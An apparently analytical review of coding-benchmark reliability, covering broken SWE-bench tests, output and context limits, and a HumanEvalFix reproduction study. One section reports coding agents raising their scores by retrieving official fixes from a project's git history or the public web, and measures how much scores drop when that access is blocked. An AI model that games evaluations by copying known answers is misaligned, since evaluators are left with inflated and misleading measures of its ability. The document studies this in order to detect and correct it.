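OpenAI looked for such wrongly rejected patches in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks it had selected in 2024 from 1,699 SWE-bench tasks that engineers had reviewed. Its audit, published in February 2026, covered 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and OpenAI concluded that 59.4% of the 138 had serious defects.

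In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required a particular implementation. One task is to make a class-diagram tool show Python's type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which isn't in the task description, so a working solution that uses any other name fails with an import error. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for functions that weren't in the task description. One description covers a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests come from a change that fixed three faults. Another 5.1% had other problems.

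The 59.4% figure applies only to tasks that were difficult for o3, and corresponds to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the whole benchmark. If all 82 were impossible, no model could score above 83.6%. The best published result at the time was 80.9%. The real ceiling is less clear, because a model can sometimes guess the missing detail or reproduce it from its training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one of these, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, and the model's reasoning included the Django version that had introduced it.

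OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the benchmark's tasks. All three reproduced details of some official fixes or task descriptions. Overly strict tests can therefore favour a model trained on the solution, because it can reproduce the names the tests require. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-Bench Pro.

SWE-Bench Pro has longer tasks. According to *SWE-Bench Pro*, the paper that introduced it, a professional engineer reviewed every problem, removed ambiguous tests and confirmed that the task was solvable. OpenAI later audited the 731 public tasks in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter flagged 286 of them. AI agents under human supervision confirmed 200 as broken (27.4% of the public tasks), and a separate review by five engineers per task put the number at 249 (34.1%).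 OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark. The true share could be higher, because neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed.

Models could still pass some of the broken 30% of tasks. The best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and it could not have exceeded 70% if all of those tasks rejected every solution. Some of them have tests so weak that an incomplete solution passes. The engineers considered this the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents in 4.1%. Models may also have passed overly strict tests because they already knew the official fix or could find it while they worked.

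### Agents that look up the fix

An agent with internet access can search for the original bug report and copy the fix. An agent without internet access may still find the fix in the project's `.git` directory, which stores its history. In some benchmark containers, that history included changes made after the bug report, among them the official fix.

In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain measured how often a coding agent retrieves a known fix. Jain works at Cursor, which makes a code editor and its own coding model, Composer. An AI auditor read the records of 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 Max on SWE-Bench Pro, without seeing which had passed. In 57% of the attempts the agent found the fix on the public web, and in 9% it searched the project's history. Of the successful solutions, 63% came from retrieving the known fix.

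Cursor then repeated the benchmark with restricted access. Before each attempt, the harness replaced the project's history with a single entry for the current code, and restored the original only for grading. It also blocked internet access except to listed package registries, the sites from which programmers install libraries. On SWE-Bench Pro, Opus 4.8 Max's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0% and Composer 2.5's from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Opus 4.6's score changed by less than one percentage point.

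Opus 4.8 Max copied solutions in 63% of its successes, or about 400 tasks, but its score fell by 14.1 points, or about 103 tasks. The model could apparently solve most of the tasks whose answers it had looked up, so the number of lookups greatly overstates how much they raised the score.

Cursor also tested SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers nine programming languages. The table shows five of the results, each at the model's highest listed effort setting.

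| Model | Open access | Restricted access | Drop in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.2% | 82.0% | 9.1 |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% | 7.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.0% | 75.2% | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 77.8% | 74.4% | 3.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.3% | 76.1% | 0.3 |

Composer 2.5 scores almost three points higher than Opus 4.6 with open access, but more than four points lower with restricted access. Every model had the same permission to search, but only those that used it benefited, and newer Claude models used it more. Weak tests can similarly favor agents that tend to skip unusual cases, and generous time limits can favor models that write slow code.

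The drop is only an approximate measure of copying. Blocking the web also removes documentation that a programmer could legitimately consult, which may account for some of the lost points. A package registry may carry a later release of the same library with the bug fixed, so the restricted scores could still be slightly too high. Jain also found that agents tried to find the answer more often when the prompt told them to keep working without stopping, so the size of the gap is specific to Cursor's setup. The evidence that open access inflated some scores is stronger, particularly since Cursor's own model had the largest drop on SWE-Bench Pro.

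SWE-bench's maintainers have since removed later changes from the project history in their containers, but Cursor used copies from before that correction. Two teams can therefore run what appears to be the same benchmark but give their agents different access to the answers because they downloaded the containers at different times.

### Following the official grader or repairing it

The best reason to follow an official grader exactly is that published scores already depend on it. In September 2025, the organisers of Terminal-Bench (2025) withheld a score that would have topped its leaderboard because the submitting company had changed the time limits. They believed the company had acted in good faith, but an agent with more time has an easier task. Private repairs to a grader also tend to favour the team that makes them, because developers look most closely at the tasks their own model failed.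 Each wrongly rejected answer they restore raises their score, and they are less likely to examine wrong answers that passed.

Following the rules exactly also reproduces their mistakes. A model that solves the class-diagram task but chooses a different function name will fail every time, on any machine. That result is reproducible, but it isn't a useful measure of the model's ability. These errors also affect comparisons between models, since the corrections by Liu, Yu and their colleagues all changed the rankings.

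Repairs work best when they produce a new version of the benchmark that applies to everyone. In February 2026 the research group Epoch AI changed the agent scaffold, environments and token limits it used for SWE-bench Verified, and scores rose significantly. The group gave the new setup a version number, retested key models and removed older results from its default graph (Epoch AI, *SWE-bench Verified*). Terminal-Bench has also moved to numbered versions.

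Reflection likewise reports separate SWE-Bench Pro results for Beam, which scored 66.1% on the original 731 tasks and 76.5% on a difficult subset of the revised version. The revision excluded ambiguous tasks, which may have raised the score, but these two results are not enough to determine how much the repairs changed it. The subset has only 51 tasks, which gives a standard error of about 6 percentage points, and they are not a random sample of the original.

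Researchers can apply new tests or a corrected parser to saved answers, which is how Yu and colleagues graded 11,041 patches without rerunning any agents. Restricting access to solutions changes what the agent does, so every model has to repeat the benchmark. A team that can run the benchmark only once should therefore hide the project history and restrict the network from the start, use the official tests, and publish its patches so that others can regrade them when the tests improve.

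## Limits on output length and context, 2022 to 2026

A corrected grader can recover credit for a saved answer only if the model finished writing it. Whether it finished depends on the token limit, and the same limit can mean different things in different software.

### Three limits

Three settings can cut an answer short:

- A new-token limit counts only what the model writes. It appears as `max_new_tokens` in Hugging Face's software and as `max_tokens` in vLLM.
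- A total limit counts the prompt and the answer together. The BigCode harness's 512-token default is one (`max_length_generation` in Cerebras' documentation).
- The context window also covers prompt and answer, but it belongs to the model, so changing the harness settings cannot raise it.

When several limits apply, the tightest one sets the maximum output length. Modular's *max_tokens_to_generate*, a reference page for an inference library, takes the smaller of the new-token limit and the total token limit minus the prompt length.

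Under the BigCode default, a 400-token prompt leaves 112 tokens for the answer. Suppose the task is to repair `has_close_elements`, and the model first uses 60 tokens to explain that the absolute value is missing. It has 52 left, and the code might end like this:

```python
    for i, a in enumerate(numbers):
        for j, b in enumerate(numbers):
            if i != j and abs(a - b) <
```

Because the output limit cuts off the code, Python reports a syntax error and the harness records a failure, although the model had found the bug. With a slightly higher limit, the code might have stopped just before its last line, `return False`. It would then be valid Python but return `None` where the tests expect `False`. The test would fail as it does for any other wrong answer, and the error message would not mention the limit.

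NVIDIA's edition of the same harness sets a limit of 1,024 new tokens for HumanEval, so after the same 400-token prompt, the model could write about nine times as much. In the comparison described earlier, the original harness's default limit caused DeepSeekCoder-Instruct 1.3B to fail eight HumanEvalFix tasks.

Gao, Khosrowshahi and colleagues (2026) explain in *GVS5H*, a study of coding models that work through a problem in several calls, that the server doesn't mention `max_tokens` in the prompt and enforces it by stopping generation abruptly. The model therefore can't plan around the limit. Some companies also cap the length of a single response. The cap for Claude Fable 5 and the GPT-5.6 models is 128,000 tokens, whatever the harness requests.

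### Why one limit for all models is not neutral

Tokenizers split the same program into different numbers of tokens. With Codex's whitespace tokens, for example, a program might take 400 tokens instead of about 570. Under a limit of 512 new tokens, only a model with those whitespace tokens could finish the program, even if a model without them would otherwise produce the same code.

Models differ much more in how much they write before answering. On LiveCodeBench, *Reasoning Shift* (2026) reports 87% for Qwen3.5-27B with an average of 22,837 reasoning tokens, and 89% for gpt-oss-120b with 10,666. The two models perform about equally well when they have room to finish (their limits were 80,000 and 100,000 tokens), but a limit of 16,000 would probably lower Qwen3.5-27B's score far more.

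Gao and colleagues gave several models the 100 most recent hard problems in LiveCodeBench. Qwen3.8-27B produced about 74,000 tokens per problem, while GPT-5.6-Terra produced about 2,700.

### Room for reasoning

The old limits were too low for reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before the answer. In most software, both parts count towards the output limit. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) allowed ordinary instruction-tuned models 2,048 output tokens and reasoning models 32,768 on a set of tests that included LiveCodeBench.

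Even a 32,000-token limit is sometimes too small for reasoning models. In *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation*, Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026) ran seven open reasoning models of 7 to 32 billion parameters at that limit. They counted an overflow whenever a model used the entire limit on reasoning and never began its answer. Most models rarely overflowed on the short functions of HumanEval+ and MBPP+, though NVIDIA's OpenReason-7B overflowed on 27.7% of tasks. On harder benchmarks, several models overflowed in more than half of their attempts.

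In 94% of all overflows, the model was repeating the same text in a loop. Long programs were not the main cause, since several models also overflowed often on a test that asks only for an input that would make a short function return a given output, where the answer is a few tokens long. Long reasoning does not by itself indicate failure, because 99% of the attempts that reached an answer after more than 16,000 reasoning tokens had no loop.

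Switching reasoning off guarantees an answer, but the effect on scores depends on the model. Qwen3-32B scored 25 percentage points higher with reasoning on for LiveCodeBench and 30 points higher for CodeContests, another set of competition problems. OLMo3-7B, which exceeded the length limit more often, did about as well or better with reasoning off on several benchmarks.

A middle course is to limit the reasoning separately. Twist and colleagues inserted the marker that ends the reasoning once a model had used a set number of tokens, then let the model write its answer in the remaining space. CodeReason-7B's average score rose by almost 20 points, but this figure is optimistic because the team picked the best limit for each model after seeing the results. Instructing models to limit their reasoning worked less well. An instruction to use at most 8,000 reasoning tokens had little effect on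 most models, and a request to keep the reasoning brief lowered Qwen3-32B's score by at least 17 points.

### Scores at different budgets

Evaluators can vary either the hard limit or the reasoning effort, a setting on many recent models that changes how much they reason without fixing a cut-off. Varying the effort has the largest effects on coding scores. *GameASG-Bench* (2026) varied it for DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 47 game-development tasks. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026), Sun, Kwon and colleagues tested eight models at several effort levels, including GPT-5.6-sol on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1. The table also includes Gao and colleagues' test of Qwen3.8-27B at different hard limits.

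| Model and benchmark | Setting | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, 100 hard LiveCodeBench problems | 128,000-token limit | 66.8% |
| | 250,000-token limit | 70.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GameASG-Bench | Low effort (mean of 37,699 reasoning tokens) | 14.9% |
| | High effort (138,232) | 40.4% |
| | Maximum effort (189,210) | 38.3% |
| GPT-5.6-sol, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | High effort | 85.4% |
| | Extra high effort | 82.0% |

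DeepSeek's model solved 7 tasks at low effort and 19 at high effort, an increase too large to attribute to chance. It solved one fewer task at maximum effort. GPT-5.6-sol solved 76 tasks at high effort and 73 at extra high, gaining five and losing eight. Sun and colleagues ran each task once per setting, so this difference could easily be ordinary variation between runs. The data do rule out the assumption that more effort reliably means a higher score.

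Gao and colleagues isolated the effect of the token limit on Qwen3.8-27B's score unusually well. They generated the answers once with a 250,000-token limit, then cut the saved text at exactly 128,000 tokens and graded it again. The small difference of 3.2 points therefore comes entirely from the limit.

With reasoning switched off, raising the token limit from 16,000 to 128,000 made little difference for most models. Kimi K3 went from 33.4% to 33%, MiniMax-M3 from 22.2% to 26%, Qwen3.5-9B from 15.0% to 18% and Qwen3.6-35B from 28.2% to 35%. Each score at the higher limit comes from one run, and repeated runs in this experiment differed by around 4.5 points, so only the increase for Qwen3.6-35B is larger than the variation between runs.

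Reasoning effort can also change how an agent gets its answer. On the original SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.6-sol read the official fix in the project history on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at extra high effort. When Sun and colleagues restricted access as Cursor had, the model's score at extra high effort fell from 77.3% to 59.1%. Part of the apparent benefit of longer reasoning came from looking up the fix more often.

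### When an agent's history outgrows the window

An agent's requests get longer as it works because each one normally contains the task, the earlier commands and their output, and sometimes the earlier reasoning. A long run can therefore fill the context window even if every answer is short. The scaffold then needs a policy for handling a full context window, and each policy can fail in a different way.

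When an agent's history fills the context window, the scaffold can cut the oldest part, but the agent may then lose the record of a failed fix and try it again. The scaffold can instead have the model summarize the history, which may keep the plan but leave out the exact error message. It can also restart the agent with only the task description. On a coding task, the edited files are still on disk after a restart, but the agent has to work out what it was doing. A scaffold with no policy for a full context window has to end the run.

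The best measurements for coding come from StepFun's *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the technical report on an open model. StepFun ran the model eight times on each of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. The baseline allowed 64,000 output tokens per turn, a context window of 256,000 tokens, 200 rounds of interaction and six hours. When the history exceeded the window, the scaffold kept only the task description and the most recent half of the history. StepFun then changed these limits.

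| Setting | Mean score | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 50.98% | – |
| 16,000 output tokens per turn | 48.03% | −2.95 |
| 16,000 output tokens per turn, no pruning | 45.22% | −5.76 |
| 100 rounds | 50.42% | −0.56 |
| Two-hour time limit | 49.72% | −1.26 |

With the 16,000-token limit, the model often ran out of tokens before writing any terminal commands. Halving the number of rounds made little difference because 88.6% of successful runs finished within 30 rounds. StepFun attributes the effect of the shorter time limit to tasks such as model training and heavy compilation.

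The model solved 23 tasks on all eight attempts, 22 on none, and the other 44 on some. From these figures, the standard error due to repeated runs is at most roughly 1.3 points for each score and about 1.9 for a difference between two scores. The combined drop of 5.76 points is well beyond what run-to-run variation would be likely to produce. The output limit and the pruning each account for about half of the drop, and either half alone could be due to chance. The results in the last two rows of the table are compatible with no effect.

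Pruning occurred in 9.41% of the successful runs, or about 34 of 363. This shows that their histories outgrew the window, but not that all of them would have failed without pruning. StepFun did not test the 64,000-token setting without it. Still, pruning was common enough that a score for this model would be hard to reproduce without knowing the pruning rule.

Restarting can help much more than this, but it is then hard to say what the score measures. Gao and colleagues tested a method that splits a problem into many calls, each with a fresh context, and keeps the plan, notes and current program in files. Under the same 128,000-token limit per call, Qwen3.8-27B's score rose from 66.8% with a single call to 92.4% with this method. Only 5.6 of those 25.6 points came from attempts in which the single call had produced no code. The method also lets the model plan, revise and see the results of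 public tests, and it used two and a half times as many output tokens.

StepFun compared the policies directly only on web search, using 200 tasks from the BrowseComp benchmark. The model scored 49.5% without context management, 57.0% with summaries, 58.0% when the scaffold kept the beginning and the most recent part of the context, and 66.0% when it discarded everything and started over. The average number of steps rose in the same order, from 86 to 302. StepFun suggests that starting over works like extra attempts. If so, a pass@1 score from an agent that restarts is closer to pass@k, even though the harness records one trial.

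Limits on each request can also have no effect. In *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (2026), Claude Opus 5 wrote programs for robots with a reasoning budget of either 32,000 or 4,000 tokens per request. Sessions under the two budgets were indistinguishable because the model typically used about 400 tokens per turn. Step 3.5 Flash evidently writes much longer turns, so a limit that doesn't affect one agent may lower another's score.

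### Finding truncated answers and choosing a limit

Most inference software records why each answer ended, and the value `length` means that the answer reached the output limit, so these answers are easy to count. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, recommends reporting every score with the limit, the distribution of actual lengths, the share of answers that reached the limit, and the conditions that stop generation.

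Reports should give the share of answers that contain no program alongside the number of attempts that reach the token limit. Qwen3.8-27B reached the 128,000-token limit in 150 of 500 attempts, but only 35 attempts yielded no code. In many of the other attempts that reached the limit, the model had already written a complete solution and was still checking it. The harness that Gao and colleagues used could extract such a program from the unfinished reasoning. Twist and colleagues chose not to, reasoning that the model had never delivered an answer. Both rules are reasonable, but they would give the same output different scores.

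The main score should count truncated answers as failures, and a second score should leave them out. For Qwen3.8-27B, leaving out the attempts without code raises the score from 66.8% to 71.8%. The second figure overestimates ability because models tend to finish the easier problems. *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them* (Guedes de Souza and Panisson, 2026) therefore also compares models on only the questions that all of them finished. On a mathematics test with a 4,096-token limit, GPT-OSS 20B had the highest score on the full set of questions, but Qwen-3 32B had the highest score on this shared set.

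A team can choose the output limit by raising it on a sample of tasks until the score stops changing. Verma's example, also from mathematics, uses Qwen3-8B with its reasoning mode off. The model scored 51.55% with a limit of 256 tokens, 91.96% with 512 and 93.25% with 1,024, and its score then stayed level up to 4,096. Raising the limit from 1,024 to 4,096 increased the average answer only from 290 to 293 tokens, because a model stops by itself when it has finished.

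This result doesn't carry over to models that loop. Raising Qwen3.8-27B's limit from 128,000 to 250,000 tokens increased its score by 3.2 points, but also increased the cost of one pass over the 100 problems by 42%, from $18.95 to $26.95. Eight attempts became unstable and used all 250,000 tokens without producing a program. In one, the model wrote the same phrase 7,743 times. Long outputs also take up GPU memory, which affects how many requests can run together. *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (2026), a study of a guessing game, reports that Gemini 3.8 Flash at high effort used up its 64,000-token limit before completing an answer, and that its reasoning expanded to fill whatever limit it was given. The researchers ran it at medium effort instead. The sensible limit is the one at which the score levels off, even if some answers still reach it.

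For single-answer benchmarks, the replay that Gao and colleagues used finds that point with the least compute. A team generates once with the highest limit it can run, saves the output, and grades it again after cutting it at each lower limit. This works only if the model isn't given the limit, and it doesn't work for agents, because their later steps depend on the earlier ones.

A hosting company may apply a lower output limit than the one requested. Gao and colleagues requested a limit of 128,000 tokens through a gateway that forwards requests to several hosts, but some hosts cut answers off sooner. One of Qwen3.6-35B's answers ended at 32,768 tokens. With reasoning on, only 34 of the model's 100 answers contained any code, and it scored 26%, compared with 35% with reasoning off. Without the recorded answer lengths, the lower score would look like evidence that reasoning makes the model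 worse at programming.

### A token budget as a test of efficiency

Some evaluators would object that lenient token limits hide a real weakness. Users pay for tokens and wait for them, so a model that needs 74,000 tokens for a problem is less useful than one that needs 2,700. Guedes de Souza and Panisson accept that it is legitimate to ask both whether a model can answer given enough tokens and whether it can answer within a budget. *Tencent WorkBuddy Bench* (2026) reports a case where the second question matters. With one of its agent scaffolds, GLM-5.2 beat GPT-5.5 by 0.43 points on coding tasks but wrote 22,000 output tokens per run, compared with 8,700, so many users would prefer GPT-5.5.

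A fixed token limit is a fair test if the evaluators choose it for a stated purpose, such as matching the longest answer a product allows, but not if it is a default that nobody chose. Token counts are also a poor substitute for cost when the models differ, because a tight limit can penalise a cheaper and more accurate model. On the 100 LiveCodeBench problems, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next wrote 21 times as many tokens as GPT-5.6-Terra, but it cost less per pass ($2.73 against $3.41) and scored higher (84.2% against 80.8%).

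Reducing an agent's token use in one place can increase it in another. Sun and colleagues compared costs on tasks that GPT-5.6-luna solved at every effort level. With reasoning switched off, the model averaged 21.5 calls per task, compared with 5.4 at low effort, and cost 4.58 times as much, because every call processes the growing history again. Evaluators who care about efficiency would do better to report the cost per solved task or the score at several budgets. Scores at several budgets would also show when the ranking depends on the limit. On grade-school mathematics, Guedes de Souza and Panisson found that Llama 3.3 70B scored 62.4% and GPT-OSS 20B scored 48.6% with 256 tokens, but GPT-OSS scored highest of the four models with 4,096.

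## An attempt to reproduce published HumanEvalFix scores, 2024 to 2025

A published score depends on the output limit and all the other settings together, and readers usually have to guess several of them. Szalontai and colleagues at Eötvös Loránd University in Budapest collected published HumanEvalFix scores and tried to infer the settings behind them. They ran some of the same models under many combinations of settings and checked which combinations reproduced the published scores. Their study appeared in the journal *Software* in July 2025.

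### Published scores and user complaints

The team found 17 papers with HumanEvalFix scores for 117 models, counting each size and each base or instruction-tuned version separately. Only 25 models appeared in at least two papers. Six of these had the same score in every paper that included them, four had slightly different scores, and 15 had significantly different ones. For the 13-billion-parameter CodeLlama-Instruct, six papers gave six scores between 15.2% and 30.5%.

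Identical published scores may not be independent confirmations. Four papers report exactly 8.7% for StarCoder, and Szalontai and colleagues suspect that later teams copied the first published figure without retesting the model.

Much of the disagreement over 15 of the 25 models also comes from one paper. *NoFunEval* used the easier variant of the benchmark, which includes docstrings, and reported the highest score for 13 of the 15. Without that paper, only six of the 15 would still have clearly different scores. Three would have scores that agree or nearly agree, and six would have a single published score. Szalontai and colleagues apparently missed the easier variant. In the peer-review record, they tell a reviewer that, to their knowledge, the dataset does not have multiple versions, although Muennighoff and colleagues published results for both variants.

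The team also read the issue page of the BigCode harness. In November 2024, 13 of its 145 entries came from users who could not reproduce an official score on one of the harness's benchmarks. Ten of these were closed or had helpful answers. Two users had loaded a differently tuned version of the model, two had run the wrong variant of a benchmark, one had generated a single answer per task at too high a temperature (0.8), and one had used an incorrect prompt that lowered pass@1 by more than 6%. Most of the others had missed the official score by only a few points. Ten cases are too few to show how common each mistake is, but someone found a specific error in six of them, while the team's experiment did not find one for any published paper.

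### Twelve models and sixty settings

Szalontai and colleagues tested 12 models from the DeepSeekCoder, CodeLlama, CodeGemma and WizardCoder families, six of them base models and six instruction-tuned. Their hardware limited them to models of at most 15 billion parameters. They varied four things:

- the prompt, which was either the format recommended by the model's developers or the harness's generic one;
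- the decoding, which was greedy or sampled at a temperature of 0.2 or 0.8;
- the length limit, which was 2,048 or 512 tokens including the prompt;
- the number format, which was BF16, FP16, FP32, or FP16 with the model quantized to 8 or 4 bits.

Quantization stores a model's weights with fewer bits, which saves memory but loses some accuracy. The options give 2 × 3 × 2 × 5 = 60 combinations. The results table in the study's preprint marks every run that combined quantization with the 512-token limit as failed, which leaves 48 scores per model. The experiments took roughly 100 GPU-hours, or about ten minutes per completed run.

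The team generated one answer per task even when sampling, and left the random seed at 0 throughout. They therefore never repeated a setting to see how much its score varied by chance. (Using more GPUs made no difference.)

### The effect of each setting

To isolate the effect of each setting, the team changed one at a time from a baseline of the recommended prompt, greedy decoding, a 2,048-token limit and BF16 without quantization. The percentages below are relative changes in the models' combined score. The table also gives repair counts, which are inferred from the percentages. These all correspond to whole numbers of repairs if the 12 models made 365 repairs at the baseline, 298 of them by the instruction-tuned models.

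| Change from the baseline | All 12 models | Six instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| 512-token limit | −19.45% (71 fewer repairs) | −19.80% (59 fewer) |
| Generic prompt | +1.64% (6 more) | −6.71% (20 fewer) |
| 4-bit quantization | −11.23% (41 fewer) | −6.71% (20 fewer) |
| 8-bit quantization | Less than 1% | +3.02% (9 more) |
| FP32 | −2.19% (8 fewer) | +1.01% (3 more) |
| FP16 | −1.64% (6 fewer) | +2.01% (6 more) |
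| Sampling at 0.2 | Less than 1% | +0.34% (1 more) |
| Sampling at 0.8 | +5.48% (20 more) | +1.34% (4 more) |

The shorter limit had the largest effect, but it lowered some models' scores far more than others'. DeepSeekCoder-Instruct 1.3B lost the eight repairs mentioned earlier, while the 6.7B version lost 28 in BF16, falling from 50.00% to 32.93%. CodeLlama-Instruct 13B, whose template is much shorter, lost only two, falling from 18.90% to 17.68%.

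The token limit also changed which prompt scored higher. With 2,048 tokens, DeepSeekCoder-Instruct 6.7B scored 50.00% with its own template and 46.34% with the generic prompt. With 512 tokens, it scored 32.93% and 37.20%, respectively. The generic prompt has no preamble, so it leaves more room for the answer. A team that compared the two prompts at the harness's default limit would have picked the wrong one. Finding this kind of interaction requires testing combinations of settings rather than changing one at a time from a single baseline.

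The 6.71% loss from the generic prompt is an average of gains and losses. CodeLlama-Instruct 7B did better with the generic prompt (24.39% against 19.51%), while the 13B version did worse (12.80% against 18.90%). Adding a fixed amount to an old score therefore cannot correct for a missing template.

The baseline is a poor choice for base models because it wraps the task in a chat template they were never trained on. The base version of CodeLlama 7B repaired one function with that template and 25 with the generic prompt. This explains why the generic prompt seems to help slightly across all 12 models, so the instruction-tuned column is the better guide.

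Four-bit quantization also affected models unevenly. CodeLlama-Instruct 13B fell from 18.90% to 12.20%, a loss of 11 repairs, while DeepSeekCoder-Instruct 1.3B gained two. The nine extra repairs with 8-bit quantization are probably due to chance, since switching between unquantized formats changed the totals by three to eight.

Sampling had little effect on the instruction-tuned models' average score but made individual scores less stable. Across the five number formats, the standard deviation of their scores was 1.74 percentage points with greedy decoding, 2.23 at a temperature of 0.2 and 2.89 at 0.8. These figures include the effect of 4-bit quantization, so they do not measure only the variation between repeated runs.

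### How many scores the team reproduced

According to the study's abstract, the team reproduced 12 of 35 published scores, but the introduction gives the total as 16 of 32. The introduction's total is left over from the May 2025 preprint, which covered 11 models. The team later added WizardCoder at a reviewer's request.

The 12 appear to be exact matches after rounding. The team also counts a result within one percentage point as a close match, and on that rule the results they describe cover 19 of the 35 scores. Ten of the remaining 16 come from *NoFunEval*. None of the 60 settings included docstrings, so the experiment could not have reproduced those scores except by accident. Another five come from the papers that introduced Coffee-Gym and WaveCoder, two projects on training code models, and Szalontai and colleagues criticise both papers for major gaps in reporting their settings. The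 last is the 9.1% for DeepSeekCoder-Instruct 1.3B in *Can It Edit?*

Matching a published score is weak evidence about what the original team did. For example, the 48 runs of CodeLlama-Instruct 13B scored between 10.37% and 23.17% and produced 20 of the 22 scores possible in that range on a 164-task benchmark. With a tolerance of one point, any published score between about 9.4% and 24.1% would have counted as reproduced. Four of this model's six published scores fall inside that range, and those are the four the reproduction team matched.

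When a reviewer questioned the tolerance, the team answered that some papers round percentages to the nearest value and others round down. For scores given to one decimal place, this accounts for a difference of at most 0.1 points.

One score can also match several unrelated settings. For CodeLlama-Instruct 7B, a published 15.2% exactly matches four runs that used 4-bit quantization, but it is also within one percentage point of unquantized runs with the 512-token limit. The original team may have quantized the model, cut its answers short, or done something else.

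Some scores count as reproduced even though the matching run used different settings from those the original paper reports. *CursorCore* reports 29.3% for DeepSeekCoder-Instruct 1.3B, which counts as reproduced because one run scored 29.27%. That run sampled at a temperature of 0.8 in FP16, and the same setup scored 25.00% in FP32 and 25.61% in BF16. But Szalontai and colleagues list *CursorCore* among the papers that used greedy decoding, and their greedy runs of this model never scored above 22.56%. The 29.27% run therefore probably matched by chance, and the published score remains unexplained.

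The preprint also shows how a missing detail can look like a mistake. In it, the team called 20 of 57 distinct published scores impossible because no whole number of repairs out of 164 gives, for example, 44.9%. The team withdrew the claim after a reviewer asked for an explanation and they realised that some papers had averaged 20 answers per task. That makes 3,280 attempts, and 1,473 successes give 44.9%.

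### Did some papers mix up base and instruction-tuned models?

Szalontai and colleagues suspect that some papers reported an instruction-tuned model's score under the base model's name. Such a mistake would matter a great deal because, as *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024) notes, most base models do poorly on HumanEvalFix because it is not a code-completion task.

The main example is the base version of DeepSeekCoder 1.3B, which has published scores of 1.2% and 16.4%. The base model reproduced the 1.2% score but never exceeded 11.59% in any setting. Only the instruction-tuned version reproduced the 16.4% score. Similarly, the base 6.7B model has a published score of 45.4% but never exceeded 35.37% in the reproduction runs, while the instruction-tuned version reached 45.12%.

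Both high scores come from *NoFunEval*, however, and its other results don't fit the suspicion well. *NoFunEval* also reports scores of 48.9% and 73.3% for the instruction-tuned versions. If Singhal and colleagues had tested an instruction-tuned model twice by mistake, its two scores should have been about the same. The match at 16.4% also required the 512-token limit and either greedy decoding or a temperature of 0.2, whereas Singhal and colleagues used 0.8. Docstrings are a simpler explanation for the high scores, since they make the task much easier for base models too.

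Szalontai and colleagues think the 9.1% that *Can It Edit?* reports for the instruction-tuned model could be a base model's score. Cassano and colleagues, who reported the score, noticed that the model was much worse at fixing bugs than at writing functions, which is typical of a base model. A mix-up is possible, but the evidence is weak because the base model came within one percentage point of 9.1% only at a temperature of 0.8. At 0.2, the temperature that Szalontai and colleagues attribute to *Can It Edit?*, it scored at most 2.44% without quantization.

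Better evidence comes from a part of the study unrelated to bug fixing. To see whether other benchmarks had the same problem, Szalontai and colleagues collected published MBPP scores for DeepSeekCoder. For the instruction-tuned 1.3B model, they list 55.4% on MBPP and 46.9% on MBPP+, citing *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2*. They list the same two scores for the base model, citing another paper. The 6.7B instruction-tuned and base models also share scores, 70.2% and 56.6%. Two such coincidences are very unlikely, so either the StarCoder 2 team or Szalontai and colleagues probably entered the base models' scores under the instruction-tuned names.

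Szalontai and colleagues made at least one such error themselves. *NoFunEval* gives 55.9% for the base version of CodeLlama 34B and 47.6% for the instruction-tuned version, but their table reverses the two. This error and the two users on the issue page who had loaded the wrong version show that the versions are easy to confuse, even if such confusion explains few of the disputed HumanEvalFix scores.

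### Two checklists

The study ends with a seven-point checklist:

1. Use the precision in which the developers released the model, or possibly FP32.
2. Avoid quantization if possible.
3. Follow the prompt format that the model's developers recommend.
4. Use greedy decoding unless the developers advise otherwise, or generate more answers per task, such as 20.
5. Set a length limit that allows complete answers.
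6. Report the model's exact name, version, tuning and number of parameters.
7. Report the harness, its settings and the version of the benchmark.

The developers of EleutherAI's harness published an earlier checklist in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024). It recommends sharing the exact prompts and preferably the code, not copying scores from other papers, publishing the model's outputs, reading a small batch of outputs before the full run, and testing for statistical significance. It concentrates on letting other people check the test, while Szalontai and colleagues mostly specify how to run it.

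The two lists conflict on prompts. Biderman and colleagues want the same prompts for every model unless there is a good reason to differ, and they oppose tuning a prompt to one model. Their evidence comes from multiple-choice science questions rather than coding. On those questions, changing the prompt style raised Mixtral-8x7B's score from 56.7% to 81.3% but lowered Falcon-7B's from 40.2% to 25.9%. For coding, a reasonable compromise is to keep the instruction identical and add only the role markers that each model was trained on. DeepSeek's preamble is a harder case because it is both ordinary text and part of the template.

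Published outputs would have settled most of the disputes in this study. Anyone could have seen whether *Can It Edit?*'s 9.1% came from unfinished functions, a faulty extraction rule or a model that didn't follow instructions. Describing settings in words is less reliable. Singhal and colleagues disclosed the docstring variant in their text, but a team looking for explanations overlooked it. The docstring would have been harder to miss in a published prompt.

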